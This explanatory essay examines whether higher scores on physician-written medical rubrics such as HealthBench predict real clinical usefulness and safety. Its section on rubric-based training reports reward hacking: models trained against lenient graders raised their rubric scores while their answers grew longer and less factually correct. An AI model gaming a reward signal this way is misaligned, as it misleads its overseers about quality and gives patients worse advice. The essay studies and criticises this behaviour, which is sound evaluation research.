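# Do gains on physician-written rubrics predict real clinical usefulness and safety?

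## What does a physician-written rubric measure, and what would it mean for it to predict benefit?

Patients and clinicians now ask medical questions every day of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. OpenAI says that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness (reported in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*). Developers need to know whether a new model gives better medical answers than the last one, and for years they mostly used exams to find out. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the 100 most cited papers on medical language models and found that 60% of the studies relied on public test sets built from medical exam questions. A computer can mark these exams easily because each question has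 one right answer. But the best models now get nearly all of the older exam questions right, and patients don't ask multiple-choice questions.

The main replacement is the physician-written rubric, a list of weighted criteria for judging one answer to one medical conversation. Developers publish rubric scores as a sign of progress, and they increasingly train models on scores of the same kind. It is an empirical question whether a higher score also means that clinicians make better decisions, patients fare better and fewer people come to harm. To know what evidence would help answer it, we first need to know what goes into the score.

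### How an answer becomes a score

Physicians write a rubric for a conversation that ends with a message from the user. Each criterion describes something the reply should do, which earns points, or something it should avoid, which loses points. A model then writes the reply, and a grader marks each criterion as met or not met. The grader can be a person, but on large tests it is nearly always another language model. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) attribute the appeal of rubrics to cost, since physicians write the criteria once and a model can apply them to any number of answers.

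The rubric score is the points earned divided by the positive points available. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a paper on training models with rubrics, gives the standard formula:

$$\text{score} = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

Here *w* is the weight of a criterion in points, and *s* is 1 if the grader marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. "Clip" means that a result below 0 counts as 0 and a result above 1 counts as 1. The denominator sums only the positive weights, so a penalty lowers the numerator without changing the denominator. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes penalties working the same way in HealthBench, the best-known test of this type.

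An invented case shows what the formula rewards. A woman writes that her 78-year-old father has had diarrhoea, has barely urinated today and has become confused. The confusion makes this an emergency. Two models reply, and the rubric has five criteria.

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to take him to hospital now | +10 | met | not met |
| Asks how long he has been ill | +5 | not met | met |
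| Explains how to give fluids | +4 | not met | met |
| Says what he can eat | +3 | not met | met |
| Suggests a follow-up appointment | +3 | not met | met |
| Score | 25 available | 10/25 = 0.40 | 15/25 = 0.60 |

Reply B scores much higher, even though following it would keep a dangerously ill man at home. The graders made no error, and every criterion is medically sensible, but the four easy criteria together are worth more than the referral, which is the one that matters. The physicians could prevent this by giving the referral more points than all the other positive criteria combined, which here means more than 15. That gets harder as rubrics grow, and HealthBench has a median of 11 criteria per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a rival Chinese benchmark. The physicians could also add a criterion worth −8 for advice to wait at home, which would lower Reply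 B's score to 7/25, or 0.28, but they would have to anticipate that mistake.

*ClinConsensus* gives no credit to an answer that covers too few criteria. This makes it harder to score by picking up scattered easy points, but a coverage threshold would not help Reply A either, because it meets only one criterion out of five.

Scores also depend on how each criterion is worded. Some criteria bundle several requirements, asking for "at least one of the following" or "all of the following". If the fluids and the food were one "at least one of" item worth 7 points, a reply that covered only the food would get all 7. To test how much bundling affects scores, Dixit and Hosseini split each bundled criterion into separate items of equal weight, changed nothing else and had the same grader mark the same answers again. On HealthBench Professional, a newer set of clinicians' conversations, splitting the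 "at least one of" items lowered scores by 8 to 16 points out of 100 in the conversations that contained them. Splitting the "all of" items raised scores, because partial credit became possible.

With both types split, the overall scores of six models fell by about 1 to 3 points and their ranking did not change. The unchanged ranking is fairly reassuring, because a claim that score gains predict benefit depends on the differences between models, and this flaw seems to shift all the models' scores together.

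Dixit and Hosseini also asked five language models to look for other faults in the criteria. By majority vote, the models judged that 56% of the criteria on HealthBench Professional were misaligned with the request or too rigid, and that 89% of the conversations lacked a criterion that the request implied. These figures are very uncertain because no physician checked them and the models agreed poorly on which criteria were faulty. Whatever the exact rates, a doctor's authorship is good evidence that a criterion is medically correct, but much weaker evidence that the total score measures the quality of an answer.

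### HealthBench and what developers do with it

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 grading criteria, and OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that the work took 11 months. Some conversations came from a language model and others from people trying to make models fail, and OpenAI selected for difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grades the responses. In the first results, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.60 and its older GPT-4o scored 0.32, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. A subset called HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 conversations on which most models did badly.

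HealthBench Professional followed in 2026, with 525 conversations in which clinicians ask for help with consultations, documentation or research. It has 1,135 criteria, only about two per conversation, so the grading of a single criterion can change a conversation's score substantially. About a third of the cases come from doctors who were deliberately looking for weaknesses, and the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The emphasis on difficult cases helps distinguish between models, but it also means that a score of 60 doesn't imply that 60% of everyday answers are good.

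The main public use of these scores is to report progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's flagship model, reports a score of 64.7 on HealthBench Professional for Astra and 60.5 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Those figures include a correction for length, because longer answers have more chances to satisfy a criterion. An answer loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so the correction lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7.

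On the original HealthBench, the same two models are only 1.3 points apart, and OpenAI thinks the test is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the strongest models, above which score differences mean little. *InclusionMed* (2026), an index of medical AI tests from a group outside OpenAI, dropped HealthBench because it barely separated the eight models tested, but kept HealthBench Professional.

In June 2026, OpenAI also cited HealthBench gains when it announced better health answers in the free version of ChatGPT. Search Engine Journal pointed out that the company had not published any of the results for outside review.

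Rubrics are also used to train models. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a grader scores them against rubrics, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company NAVER, describes a typical case. NAVER trained a fairly small model, meant to run on a hospital's own computers, partly on 10,000 simulated conversations with rubrics. It reported that the model's score on HealthBench Hard rose from 23.8 to 51.5 in the mode where the model reasons before it answers, higher than every other model in the comparison, including much larger commercial ones.

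The scores are not corrected for length, and another language model wrote the training rubrics. Physicians were involved only through HealthBench itself. The small model may handle hard health conversations better than far larger systems, or it may have become very good at writing the kind of answer that earns points, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

An average score can also hide losses. *Cura 1T* (2026), which describes another medical model, reports that one round of tuning raised the model's HealthBench Professional score from 0.503 to 0.601, while answers in one subset of the conversations became markedly worse. The developers discarded that round despite the higher overall score.

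### The chain from score to patient

A higher rubric score translates into benefit for a patient only if the score reflects the quality of advice in real use, the better advice changes what the user decides, and that decision changes what happens to the patient.

*How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?* (2026) distinguishes two ways the first link can fail. A test lacks construct validity if it doesn't measure the ability it claims to measure, and it lacks ecological validity if it ignores how people really use the models. The case of the confused father, where Reply B ranks first, is a failure of construct validity.

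For ecological validity, suppose the daughter doesn't mention the confusion because she attributes it to tiredness. The model now has to ask a question to reach the right reply, and a rubric written for the fuller message may not test whether it asks. Gathering missing information is a relative weakness even on the benchmark. *InclusionMed* sorted the criteria of HealthBench Professional into eight types, and the ten highest-ranked models in its index did worst on gathering and clarifying information, with a median pass rate of 66%.

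A benchmark's mix of cases can also keep its score from predicting benefit. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026), published in *BMJ Mental Health*, identified 332 mental health conversations among the 5,000 in HealthBench. Of those 332, 27% concern postpartum depression, 4.5% suicidal crisis and 0.9%, or about three conversations, psychosis. A model could become much worse at talking to people with psychosis and its overall score would hardly change. A hospital can therefore learn very little from that score about whether a model is safe for a psychiatric service.

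The second link depends on what the person does with the answer. The daughter might already have been on her way to the car, in which case perfect advice changes nothing. She might not believe the chatbot, or she might stop reading too early. Graders read every answer to the end, but in one answer reproduced in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the instruction to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters, and a frightened relative may not read that far.

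The problem is slightly different for clinicians, many of whom would use the model as a copilot that advises them but leaves the decision to them. A doctor who already had the right plan gains nothing from good advice, but if a confident wrong suggestion leads them to drop that plan, they do harm they would not have done alone.

At the third link, outcomes depend on more than the advice. Many people recover regardless of the advice they get. Others get the right advice and try to follow it but can't reach a hospital, or reach one and don't respond to treatment.

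A hypothetical example shows how a gain in the quality of advice can shrink before it reaches patients. Suppose 1,000 families write to a model about the same emergency, and a better model gives a clear hospital referral to 950 of them instead of 850. Of the extra 100 families, perhaps 60 would have gone to hospital anyway or will stay at home regardless, so 40 change their decision. If going to hospital prevents serious harm in one in ten of those 40 cases, four patients benefit. A gain of 10 percentage points in clear referrals has become a gain of 0.4 percentage points in patient outcomes. That can still be well worth having, but a small study would be very unlikely to detect it.

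A higher rubric score can also come with harm to patients. A model that sends everyone to hospital would always meet the referral criterion, but it would harm people with mild illness. Rubrics for their conversations therefore need criteria that penalize needless alarm.

Studies of medical AI measure different points along this chain. A process measure records what clinicians did or wrote down, such as whether the doctor who saw the father checked his kidney function and chose an appropriate treatment plan. A patient outcome is what happened to the patient, such as whether the father's treatment failed and whether he recovered, needed a hospital bed, or died. A surrogate endpoint is a quicker measurement that researchers use in place of a patient outcome because they expect it to predict that outcome. For example, they may measure blood pressure instead of strokes, because blood pressure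 responds to a drug within weeks while strokes take years to count.

A process measure can serve as a surrogate endpoint. Anyone who cites a HealthBench gain as evidence of benefit is also using the rubric score as a surrogate, one even further from the patient than a process measure. Researchers can test whether a surrogate is valid by measuring both it and the outcome.

### Helping, and predicting help

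Alaa and colleagues borrow the idea of predictive validity from psychological testing. A test has predictive validity if its scores correlate with a later, independent result it is meant to predict. Their running example is the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire on the severity of depression. Researchers compared answers to its question about suicidal thoughts with later suicide attempts and deaths. For medical language models, Alaa and colleagues propose comparing a model's accuracy on exam cases with its accuracy on similar real patients, using hospital records. The same approach would work for rubrics, with appropriate treatment plans or patient outcomes as the later result.

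Alaa and colleagues also see no compelling reason to assume that a good licensing exam score means much the same for a model as for a doctor. Studies have examined whether doctors' scores are related to how their careers turn out. But a person who passes the exam usually has many other abilities that a model with the same score may lack, so any claim that a model's score predicts its performance in practice has to be tested on models.

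Whether an AI tool helps is a separate question from whether a higher rubric score means more help. Take one clinic and one measure of success, such as the share of patients who get an appropriate plan. Let *Y₀* be that share when clinicians work without the tool and *Y* the share when they work with a given model, so the model's benefit is *Y − Y₀*. Researchers can test whether the tool helps with one model and a comparison group that has no tool, but they need several models with different scores in the same use to test whether score gains predict benefit. The difference in benefit between two models is *(Y₁ − Y₀) − (Y₂ − Y₀)*. *Y₀* cancels out, so the second question doesn't require a group without the tool.

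The answers can point in opposite directions, as two invented clinics show. The figures are percentages of patients with an appropriate plan.

| | No tool | Model scoring 0.40 | Model scoring 0.55 | Model scoring 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic 1 | 60 | 72 | 72 | 71 |
| Clinic 2 | 60 | 48 | 53 | 58 |

In Clinic 1, every model helps a good deal, but the rubric score is useless for choosing among them. In Clinic 2, the score predicts performance perfectly, but the clinicians would do better with no tool. If a trial in Clinic 1 compared only the 0.70 model with no tool, it would succeed, and a developer might well cite it in support of the benchmark. The trial wouldn't support the benchmark, because it wouldn't test whether models with higher scores help more.

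Real comparisons would be harder to interpret. Three models are very few for a correlation, and models with different scores also differ in speed, answer length and how much people trust them. The word "gain" is also ambiguous. A newer model might outscore an older one because it knows more medicine, in which case it could easily be more useful too. Or a developer might train a model on rubrics until its score goes up, which can lead to reward hacking, where the model raises the measured reward while moving away from what the reward was meant to represent. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a case in which training raised the rubric score while the answers did worse on physician criteria held out from training. So a correlation found across models that weren't trained on rubrics might not hold once developers start training on them.

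OpenAI states in its system card for Astra that gains on HealthBench Professional have been "much more predictive" of improvement in its other internal evaluations than gains on the older HealthBench variants have been. This is the right kind of claim because it compares changes in one measure with changes in another. But the predicted improvement is on other tests, which OpenAI does not identify, and agreement among tests is evidence about at most the first link of the chain. *InclusionMed* gives HealthBench Professional a fifth of the weight in its index, but treats clinical benefit as needing separate assessment.

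## How far do physicians, automated graders and other tests agree with the rubrics?

If two graders give the same answer different scores, at least part of each score is noise, which can't predict what happens to a patient. Repeatability therefore limits how well rubric scores could predict clinical benefit.

### How noise limits prediction

Statisticians call the repeatable share of a measure its reliability. At a reliability of 0.6, 60% of the variation in scores reflects real differences and 40% is random error. Random error spreads the scores out without making them move with anything else, so it weakens every correlation. For two measures *x* and *y* with reliabilities *Rₓ* and *Rᵧ*, the correlation that researchers observe is

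$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

Here *r*(true) is the correlation the two measures would have if neither contained any error. It can't exceed 1, so the observed correlation can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities.

As a hypothetical example, if a rubric score had a reliability of 0.6 and clinicians' ratings of harm had a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation between them could be at most 0.55 (the square root of 0.6 × 0.5), even if the quality of an answer completely determined its harm. If the true correlation were 0.7, researchers would observe about 0.38. They might well conclude that the rubric is a poor predictor, even though noisy measurement would account for much of the shortfall from a perfect correlation.

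The formula assumes that errors in the two measures are unrelated. If the same language model grades both tests and scores long answers too high, its errors shift both scores in the same direction, and the correlation can come out too high.

HealthBench can easily separate GPT-4o from o3, but it is much less reliable for comparing recent models with nearly the same scores.

### Where physicians disagree

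OpenAI released physicians' verdicts along with HealthBench so that others could check its grader. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes these verdicts to find out where disagreement comes from. The data contain 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one answer in one conversation. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

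Because 77% of all the verdicts were "met", two physicians who gave verdicts at random at that rate would disagree only about 35% of the time. Comparing the observed disagreement with that figure gives a rough reliability of only about 0.36 for one physician's verdict on one criterion.

Borgohain and Mariathas first fitted a statistical model that attributed 15.8% of the variation in the verdicts to the criterion, 2.4% to the physician and 81.8% to everything else. That 81.8% includes real differences between answers in whether they meet a criterion, so it is not all noise.

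Their second analysis is more useful here because it directly tests what predicts whether physicians disagree on a case. The criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation. Removing the votes of seven unusually strict or lenient physicians lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. No two medical specialties differed reliably. Most of the disagreement seems to depend on the particular combination of answer and criterion, so rewriting the vaguest criteria or replacing a few graders would probably not remove much of it.

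One feature of the conversations did make a clear difference. Physicians had separately tagged some as missing context or ambiguously worded, and others as involving genuine medical uncertainty.

| Type of conversation | Share of cases on which physicians split |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Missing information more than doubled the odds that doctors disagreed about a reply, while real medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Doctors apparently find it easier to agree that an answer describes an open question fairly than to judge a reply to a message that leaves something out.

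For example, if the confused father's daughter doesn't mention his confusion, one physician might accept advice about fluids because nothing in her message suggests an emergency, and another might reject it because the model didn't ask how he was behaving. In the HealthBench data, physicians disagreed on 30.0% of cases about seeking context and 25.8% of cases about emergency referrals, compared with 19.2% of cases about expressing uncertainty. Rubric grades are therefore least repeatable on some of the behaviours that matter most for safety. However, missing information explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

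A serious limitation of the data is that 94.1% of the cases have exactly two graders, so when they disagree, there is no majority to suggest which physician is the outlier. No physician graded the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas can't separate stable differences of opinion from lapses of attention. They cite a study in which pathologists who reread borderline breast biopsies matched their own earlier reading only 53% of the time, so lapses could explain much of the disagreement. The data also cover just 34 criteria that recur across conversations, out of more than 48,000 in the benchmark.

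All this matters less for a model's overall score than for the score of a single answer, because random errors largely cancel out over thousands of verdicts. Suppose, as another invented example, that a grader reverses one verdict in five at random. A model that truly meets 70% of the criteria would appear to meet 62%, and one that truly meets 60% would appear to meet 56%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 6, but the better model still scores higher. Errors cancel out much less on HealthBench Professional, which has far fewer criteria, and almost not at all in the score of one reply to one patient.

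Averaging does nothing about errors that lean the same way every time, and those are the main worry with automated graders.

### How accurate are the automated graders?

OpenAI checked GPT-4.1, HealthBench's grader, against the physicians' verdicts. It reached a macro F1 of 0.709, according to Borgohain and Mariathas. This measure gives equal weight to performance on "met" and "not met", so a grader can't do well by marking everything as met. Physicians compared with one another scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the conversation's theme. The model therefore agrees with a physician about as well as another physician does.

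Results from MedHELM, a broad set of medical tests for language models, are similar. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a panel of language models scored 0.47 with clinicians, and clinicians scored 0.43 with one another. Borgohain and Mariathas suspect that the models scored slightly higher because they are more consistent, and doubt that the models are better judges.

Matching a typical physician is a respectable result, but one automated grader still isn't equivalent to a large group of physicians. Physicians have different grading habits, which partly cancel out across the group. If GPT-4.1 gives credit too readily for a certain phrase, it will do so in every conversation that contains it.

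Graders also differ a great deal from one another. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compared five candidate graders with the majority vote of a reference panel, using answers from a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to 1,000 medical prompts. A false positive is a criterion that the grader marked as met and the panel did not, and a false negative is the reverse. Both figures are shares of all verdicts.

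| Grader | Agreement with panel | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% |

Qwen3-30B-A3B made nearly all its grading errors in the answer's favour. On a fixed test, a grader like this inflates every model's score. It also narrows the gaps between models, because weaker answers have more unmet criteria that the grader can wrongly mark as met. This bias is a nuisance, but checking a sample of the verdicts can reveal it.

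False positives do more damage than false negatives when a developer trains a model against the grader. Suppose a criterion requires the reply to tell the daughter to take her father to hospital now, and the grader also accepts "severe dehydration sometimes needs hospital care". Training then rewards the weaker sentence and makes it more common. A false negative mostly slows learning, because it withholds the reward from an answer that met the criterion.

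A grader's measured error rate can therefore become out of date. A developer might find 5% false positives before training and accept that, but training moves the model towards the kinds of answer that the grader misjudges. In the paper's medical training runs with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, a growing share of the newly earned credits was undeserved.

The 92.6% for GPT-5 is also less impressive than it looks, because the reference panel consists of three language models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) that each reach a macro F1 of only about 0.79 to 0.81 against human graders. The table is good evidence that some graders are much worse than others, but it can't show mistakes that all the language models share. A developer who replaces a weak grader with a strong one will keep those mistakes.

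Agreement seems to be much worse when language models judge the severity of harm. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) had five fairly small models score 2,849 medical answers from 0 to 1 on seven kinds of harm. One model's scores for social harm, which includes stereotyping, were about twice the panel's average. Another model's scores for factual errors were 0.4 times the average. They also cite earlier work by Nasser that found agreement of 0.042 between language models, where 0 is the level expected by chance.

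No clinician judged the harm in *No-Harm-Jury*, and one of the five judges had written the answers, so we can learn little from the experiment about how dangerous the answers were. The results do suggest that specific yes-or-no criteria are sensible, because they leave a grader less room to apply its own scale of severity. They also mean that researchers shouldn't treat another language model's harm scores as the truth when testing a rubric.

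### Do the points rest on evidence?

The agreement figures for HealthBench cover whether an answer meets a criterion, not whether the criterion deserves its points. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) object in *GAPS* that people wrote and weighted HealthBench's criteria "without a transparent rationale" for putting one ahead of another. They also object that nothing formally links the criteria to the hierarchy of medical evidence, which ranks guidelines and systematic reviews above single trials, and trials above observational studies. The same advice could earn 3 points in one physician's rubric and 8 in another's, and a reader couldn't find out why.

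One alternative is a program that writes rubrics from a clinical guideline and the research behind it, with a citation for each criterion. It sorts the positive criteria into must-have, should-have and nice-to-have. Any critical error, such as recommending a drug the patient must not take, reduces the whole score to zero. Language models do the grading, and they agreed with five senior clinicians on 90% of verdicts.

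The objection has merit because trial evidence brings some information about patients into the rubric. If a trial showed that a treatment prolongs life, a criterion that requires the treatment has a known connection to an outcome. A criterion based on one physician's opinion may be just as good, but nobody can check whether it is.

A defender of HealthBench could reply that guidelines don't cover much of what patients ask. No trial establishes how many points a reply should get for calming a frightened relative or for putting the hospital referral in its first sentence. Chen, Sun and colleagues tested their method on 92 questions about one type of lung cancer, a subject with unusually detailed guidelines. They are also promoting a rival benchmark, and its weights depend partly on judgment too. A guideline can establish that a treatment is essential, but the designers still have to decide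 how many more points it should get than a helpful detail.

It's also unclear whether the zero-score rule would catch Reply B in the case of the confused father. Reply B leaves out the referral but doesn't recommend anything forbidden. A reply that omits a must-have item loses credit but doesn't trigger the rule. The rule would apply only if the graders read the advice about fluids as endorsing staying at home.

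### Agreement with other tests

If experts can't settle the weights by argument, researchers can instead check whether HealthBench scores agree with a separate measure of safety. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried this on a small scale in *Beyond the Leaderboard*. Their main project was MedCheck, a 46-item checklist that they used to judge 56 medical benchmarks. Only one of the 56 came with even preliminary data connecting its scores to clinical performance.

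Chen, Yu and colleagues then compared HealthBench with MedSafetyBench, which tests how models respond to harmful medical requests, and found a correlation of 0.701 across only three models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had almost the same HealthBench score, 0.155 and 0.150, while o3 scored 0.599, so the correlation depends heavily on o3. With three data points, two unrelated measures would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about half the time. They call the analysis exploratory, and it includes too few models to be treated as more than that.

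Another of their comparisons, again using three models, shows how easily so few models can produce high correlations. Three other benchmarks each had a correlation above 0.93 with a set of published clinical cases. One of them was MedQA, a set of exam questions of the type that rubrics were meant to improve on.

The correlation isn't evidence about patients, because neither HealthBench nor MedSafetyBench includes patients who acted on the advice. A larger sample would make the correlation more precise but wouldn't change this. Newer models tend to be better at most things, including following instructions, recalling medical knowledge and refusing dangerous requests. So two medical tests will usually agree, and a medical test will probably agree with a coding test too. General ability could produce all of this agreement without any change in what patients do after reading an answer.

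A comparison with clinicians' judgments of harm would be more informative. The best candidate is NOHARM (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, *First, do NOHARM*), a benchmark built from 100 real cases in which a doctor wrote to a specialist for advice, plus 1,000 variants of those cases. For each case, physicians listed actions a doctor might plausibly take, 4,249 in all. Specialists then rated how far each action's benefit outweighed its harm, and how severe the harm would be. A model loses credit for recommending a harmful action or leaving out a necessary one.

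The experts' ratings of clearly appropriate or inappropriate actions fell within two points of one another 95.5% of the time. Coming within two points is a looser standard than matching on "met" or "not met", so this figure doesn't show that these experts agree with one another more than HealthBench's physicians do.

Depending on the model, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained an error that could have caused severe harm. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, where the model failed to recommend something the patient needed.

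The omissions support rubrics against the common complaint that they reward completeness. An incomplete answer can be dangerous, and a model that learns to cover more of the necessary steps might really become safer. But this benefit isn't guaranteed. When Wu and colleagues prompted the systems to be more complete, general-purpose models improved, while specialized clinical tools that look up medical sources got worse.

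More complete advice helps only if it affects the decision. In a randomized part of the study, 101 physicians wrote management plans with and without AI assistance. Assistance improved the plans, but the physicians often left out useful recommendations from the model and still scored below many AI systems working alone.

In NOHARM, models' scores on the public cases correlated at 0.95 with their scores on cases that Wu and colleagues kept private. Averages over many cases can therefore be repeatable despite noise, at least when the models differ widely in ability.

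These ratings still cover only potential harm in written advice, so a strong correlation between HealthBench and NOHARM would support only the link between HealthBench scores and the quality of the advice. It would be much better evidence than the three-model comparison, though, because Wu and colleagues tested 45 language models, enough to check whether HealthBench scores predict severe errors better than exam results or release dates do.

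## Does training for a higher rubric score make medical answers better?

Training experiments compare one model's answers before and after training that raises its rubric score. This largely avoids the problem that models with different rubric scores also differ in general ability. If the rubric measures quality, judges who haven't seen the rubric should also find the later answers better.

### How the training works

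Developers usually train on rubrics with a procedure called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which repeats four steps many times:

1. The model reads a medical question and writes several answers, often 8 or 16.
2. A grader marks each answer against the question's rubric.
3. The procedure adds up the points and converts the total into one reward per answer.
4. It adjusts the model so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and answers with below-average rewards become less likely.

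The strength of the adjustment depends on how far an answer's reward *R* lies from the group's average, measured in standard deviations:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{sd}(R)}$$

Suppose the model writes eight answers to the confused father's daughter. Four are like Reply A, which says to take him to hospital and scores 0.40, and four are like Reply B, which leaves out that advice and scores 0.60. The average is 0.50, so the advantage *A* is about +0.9 for each answer like Reply B and −0.9 for each answer like Reply A. After this step, the model is slightly more likely to leave out the hospital advice when it answers similar messages. No physician reads the answers during training and no patient acts on them, so nothing corrects the mistake.

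### Why easy criteria can make up for a missed one

Let *p* be the probability that the model meets a criterion and *w* the criterion's weight. If all the weights are positive, the expected reward is

$$E[R] = \frac{\sum_i w_i p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Each criterion adds to this sum separately, so meeting one more often earns the same extra reward whatever else the answer contains. A model can therefore make up for points it misses on a hard criterion by meeting easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* points out that a correct decision about urgency may earn no more than a reminder to drink enough fluids, although the decision takes clinical reasoning that the model doesn't reliably have.

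Suppose the model recommends hospital in 30% of its answers to the daughter and meets each of the four easier criteria in 40%, for an expected reward of 0.36. If training teaches it to meet the easier criteria every time, but it now recommends hospital in only 10% of answers, the expected reward rises to 0.64.

Real training rubrics can be much longer than the invented one for the father. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reproduces a rubric with 32 criteria, worth 233 points, for someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Listing the urgent warning signs earns 10 points, and describing whiplash or muscle strain earns 7. An answer that leaves out the warning signs therefore loses only about 4% of the available score.

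### When the grader gives undeserved credit

Some of the reward in training comes from grading mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, measured how much. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical questions in two runs that differed only in the grader. One run used GPT-4o-mini and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, which had agreed much more often with the reference panel of three stronger models.

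Every 25 training steps, the researchers tested the model on 300 questions it hadn't trained on and examined the criteria for which it had newly earned credit. They counted a new credit as undeserved if all three panel models rejected it. With GPT-4o-mini, the weak grader, the undeserved share of new credits, weighted by points, rose from 39% to 65%. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Two larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed about the same rise with GPT-4o-mini, so the problem isn't confined to very small models.

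The weaker grader's mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. It counted a criterion as met when the answer satisfied only some of its parts, only implied the required point, or was merely on the right topic. The strong grader made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, but only about a seventh as often.

A developer watching only the training reward would have missed the damage. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the reward rose until the end of training, while the panel's score levelled off around step 250. The model's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong grader, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

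The researchers also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They showed the model the rubric, let it write answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. That likelihood stopped rising around when the panel's score did. This measure is useful for deciding when to stop training, but not for judging whether the rubric rewards the right things.

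### Why a good grader isn't enough

The run with the strong grader produced the more worrying result. The three panel models compared answers from before and after training. They chose the trained model's answer on 85.8% of the questions when they judged with the rubrics, but the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when they judged without them.

They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities without seeing the rubrics. The researchers did this for medical questions like those in the training set and again for HealthBench conversations.

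| Quality | Medical questions, before → after | HealthBench, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 → 5.63 | 4.60 → 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 → 4.00 | 4.78 → 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 → 2.80 | 5.42 → 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 → 4.82 | 5.82 → 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 → 5.61 | 5.11 → 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 → 3.89 | 4.64 → 4.41 |

The rubric-free judges had instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter accurate answer. The training produced answers much like that long list, so the instructions were not neutral, and judges with different instructions might have been more forgiving.

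Factual correctness also fell, which is harder to dismiss as a matter of taste. The answers to the medical questions grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and the number of incorrect claims grew too. The share of claims that were wrong was almost unrelated to how many of the rubric's content criteria an answer met. So the model probably made more errors mainly because it made more claims, but those errors still matter to a patient who acts on one.

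The HealthBench column is more relevant to physician-written rubrics. The trained model's HealthBench score rose from 0.212 to 0.308, while its overall rating without rubrics fell slightly. In the 718 conversations where both ways of judging produced a winner, the trained model won 68% with the rubrics and 43% without them. This reversal is much weaker than on the other medical questions, but the higher score still didn't come with answers that the rubric-free judges preferred.

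The researchers think the cause is what the rubrics leave out. In the training rubrics, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain format. Only 8.6% depended on an answer being correct or avoiding something undesirable. After training, the model met 42.5% of the criteria for containing something, by weight, up from 27.6%, but its rate on the criteria about errors and unwanted content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

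A rubric penalizes only the errors it lists. Suppose a reply to the daughter explains correctly how to give fluids and then recommends a dangerous dose of an anti-diarrhoeal drug. If no criterion covers that drug, the reply gets its points for the fluid advice and loses none for the dose. Physicians can usually list what a good answer should contain, but they can't foresee every way a long answer might go wrong. They can add a general criterion against medical errors, but then the grader has to spot the error without help, and one such criterion has little effect on the score when there are thirty others.

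HealthBench's rubrics are better balanced, with 76.1% of the weight on content and 22.5% on correctness and things to avoid. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* links the weaker reversal on HealthBench to this balance. This balance may explain the verdicts of the judges who used the rubrics, but it can't explain why the rubric-free ratings fell less, because those judges never saw the rubrics and the model hadn't trained on them. A likelier reason is that the HealthBench answers became only 1.7 times as long, compared with 2.8 times for the other medical questions.

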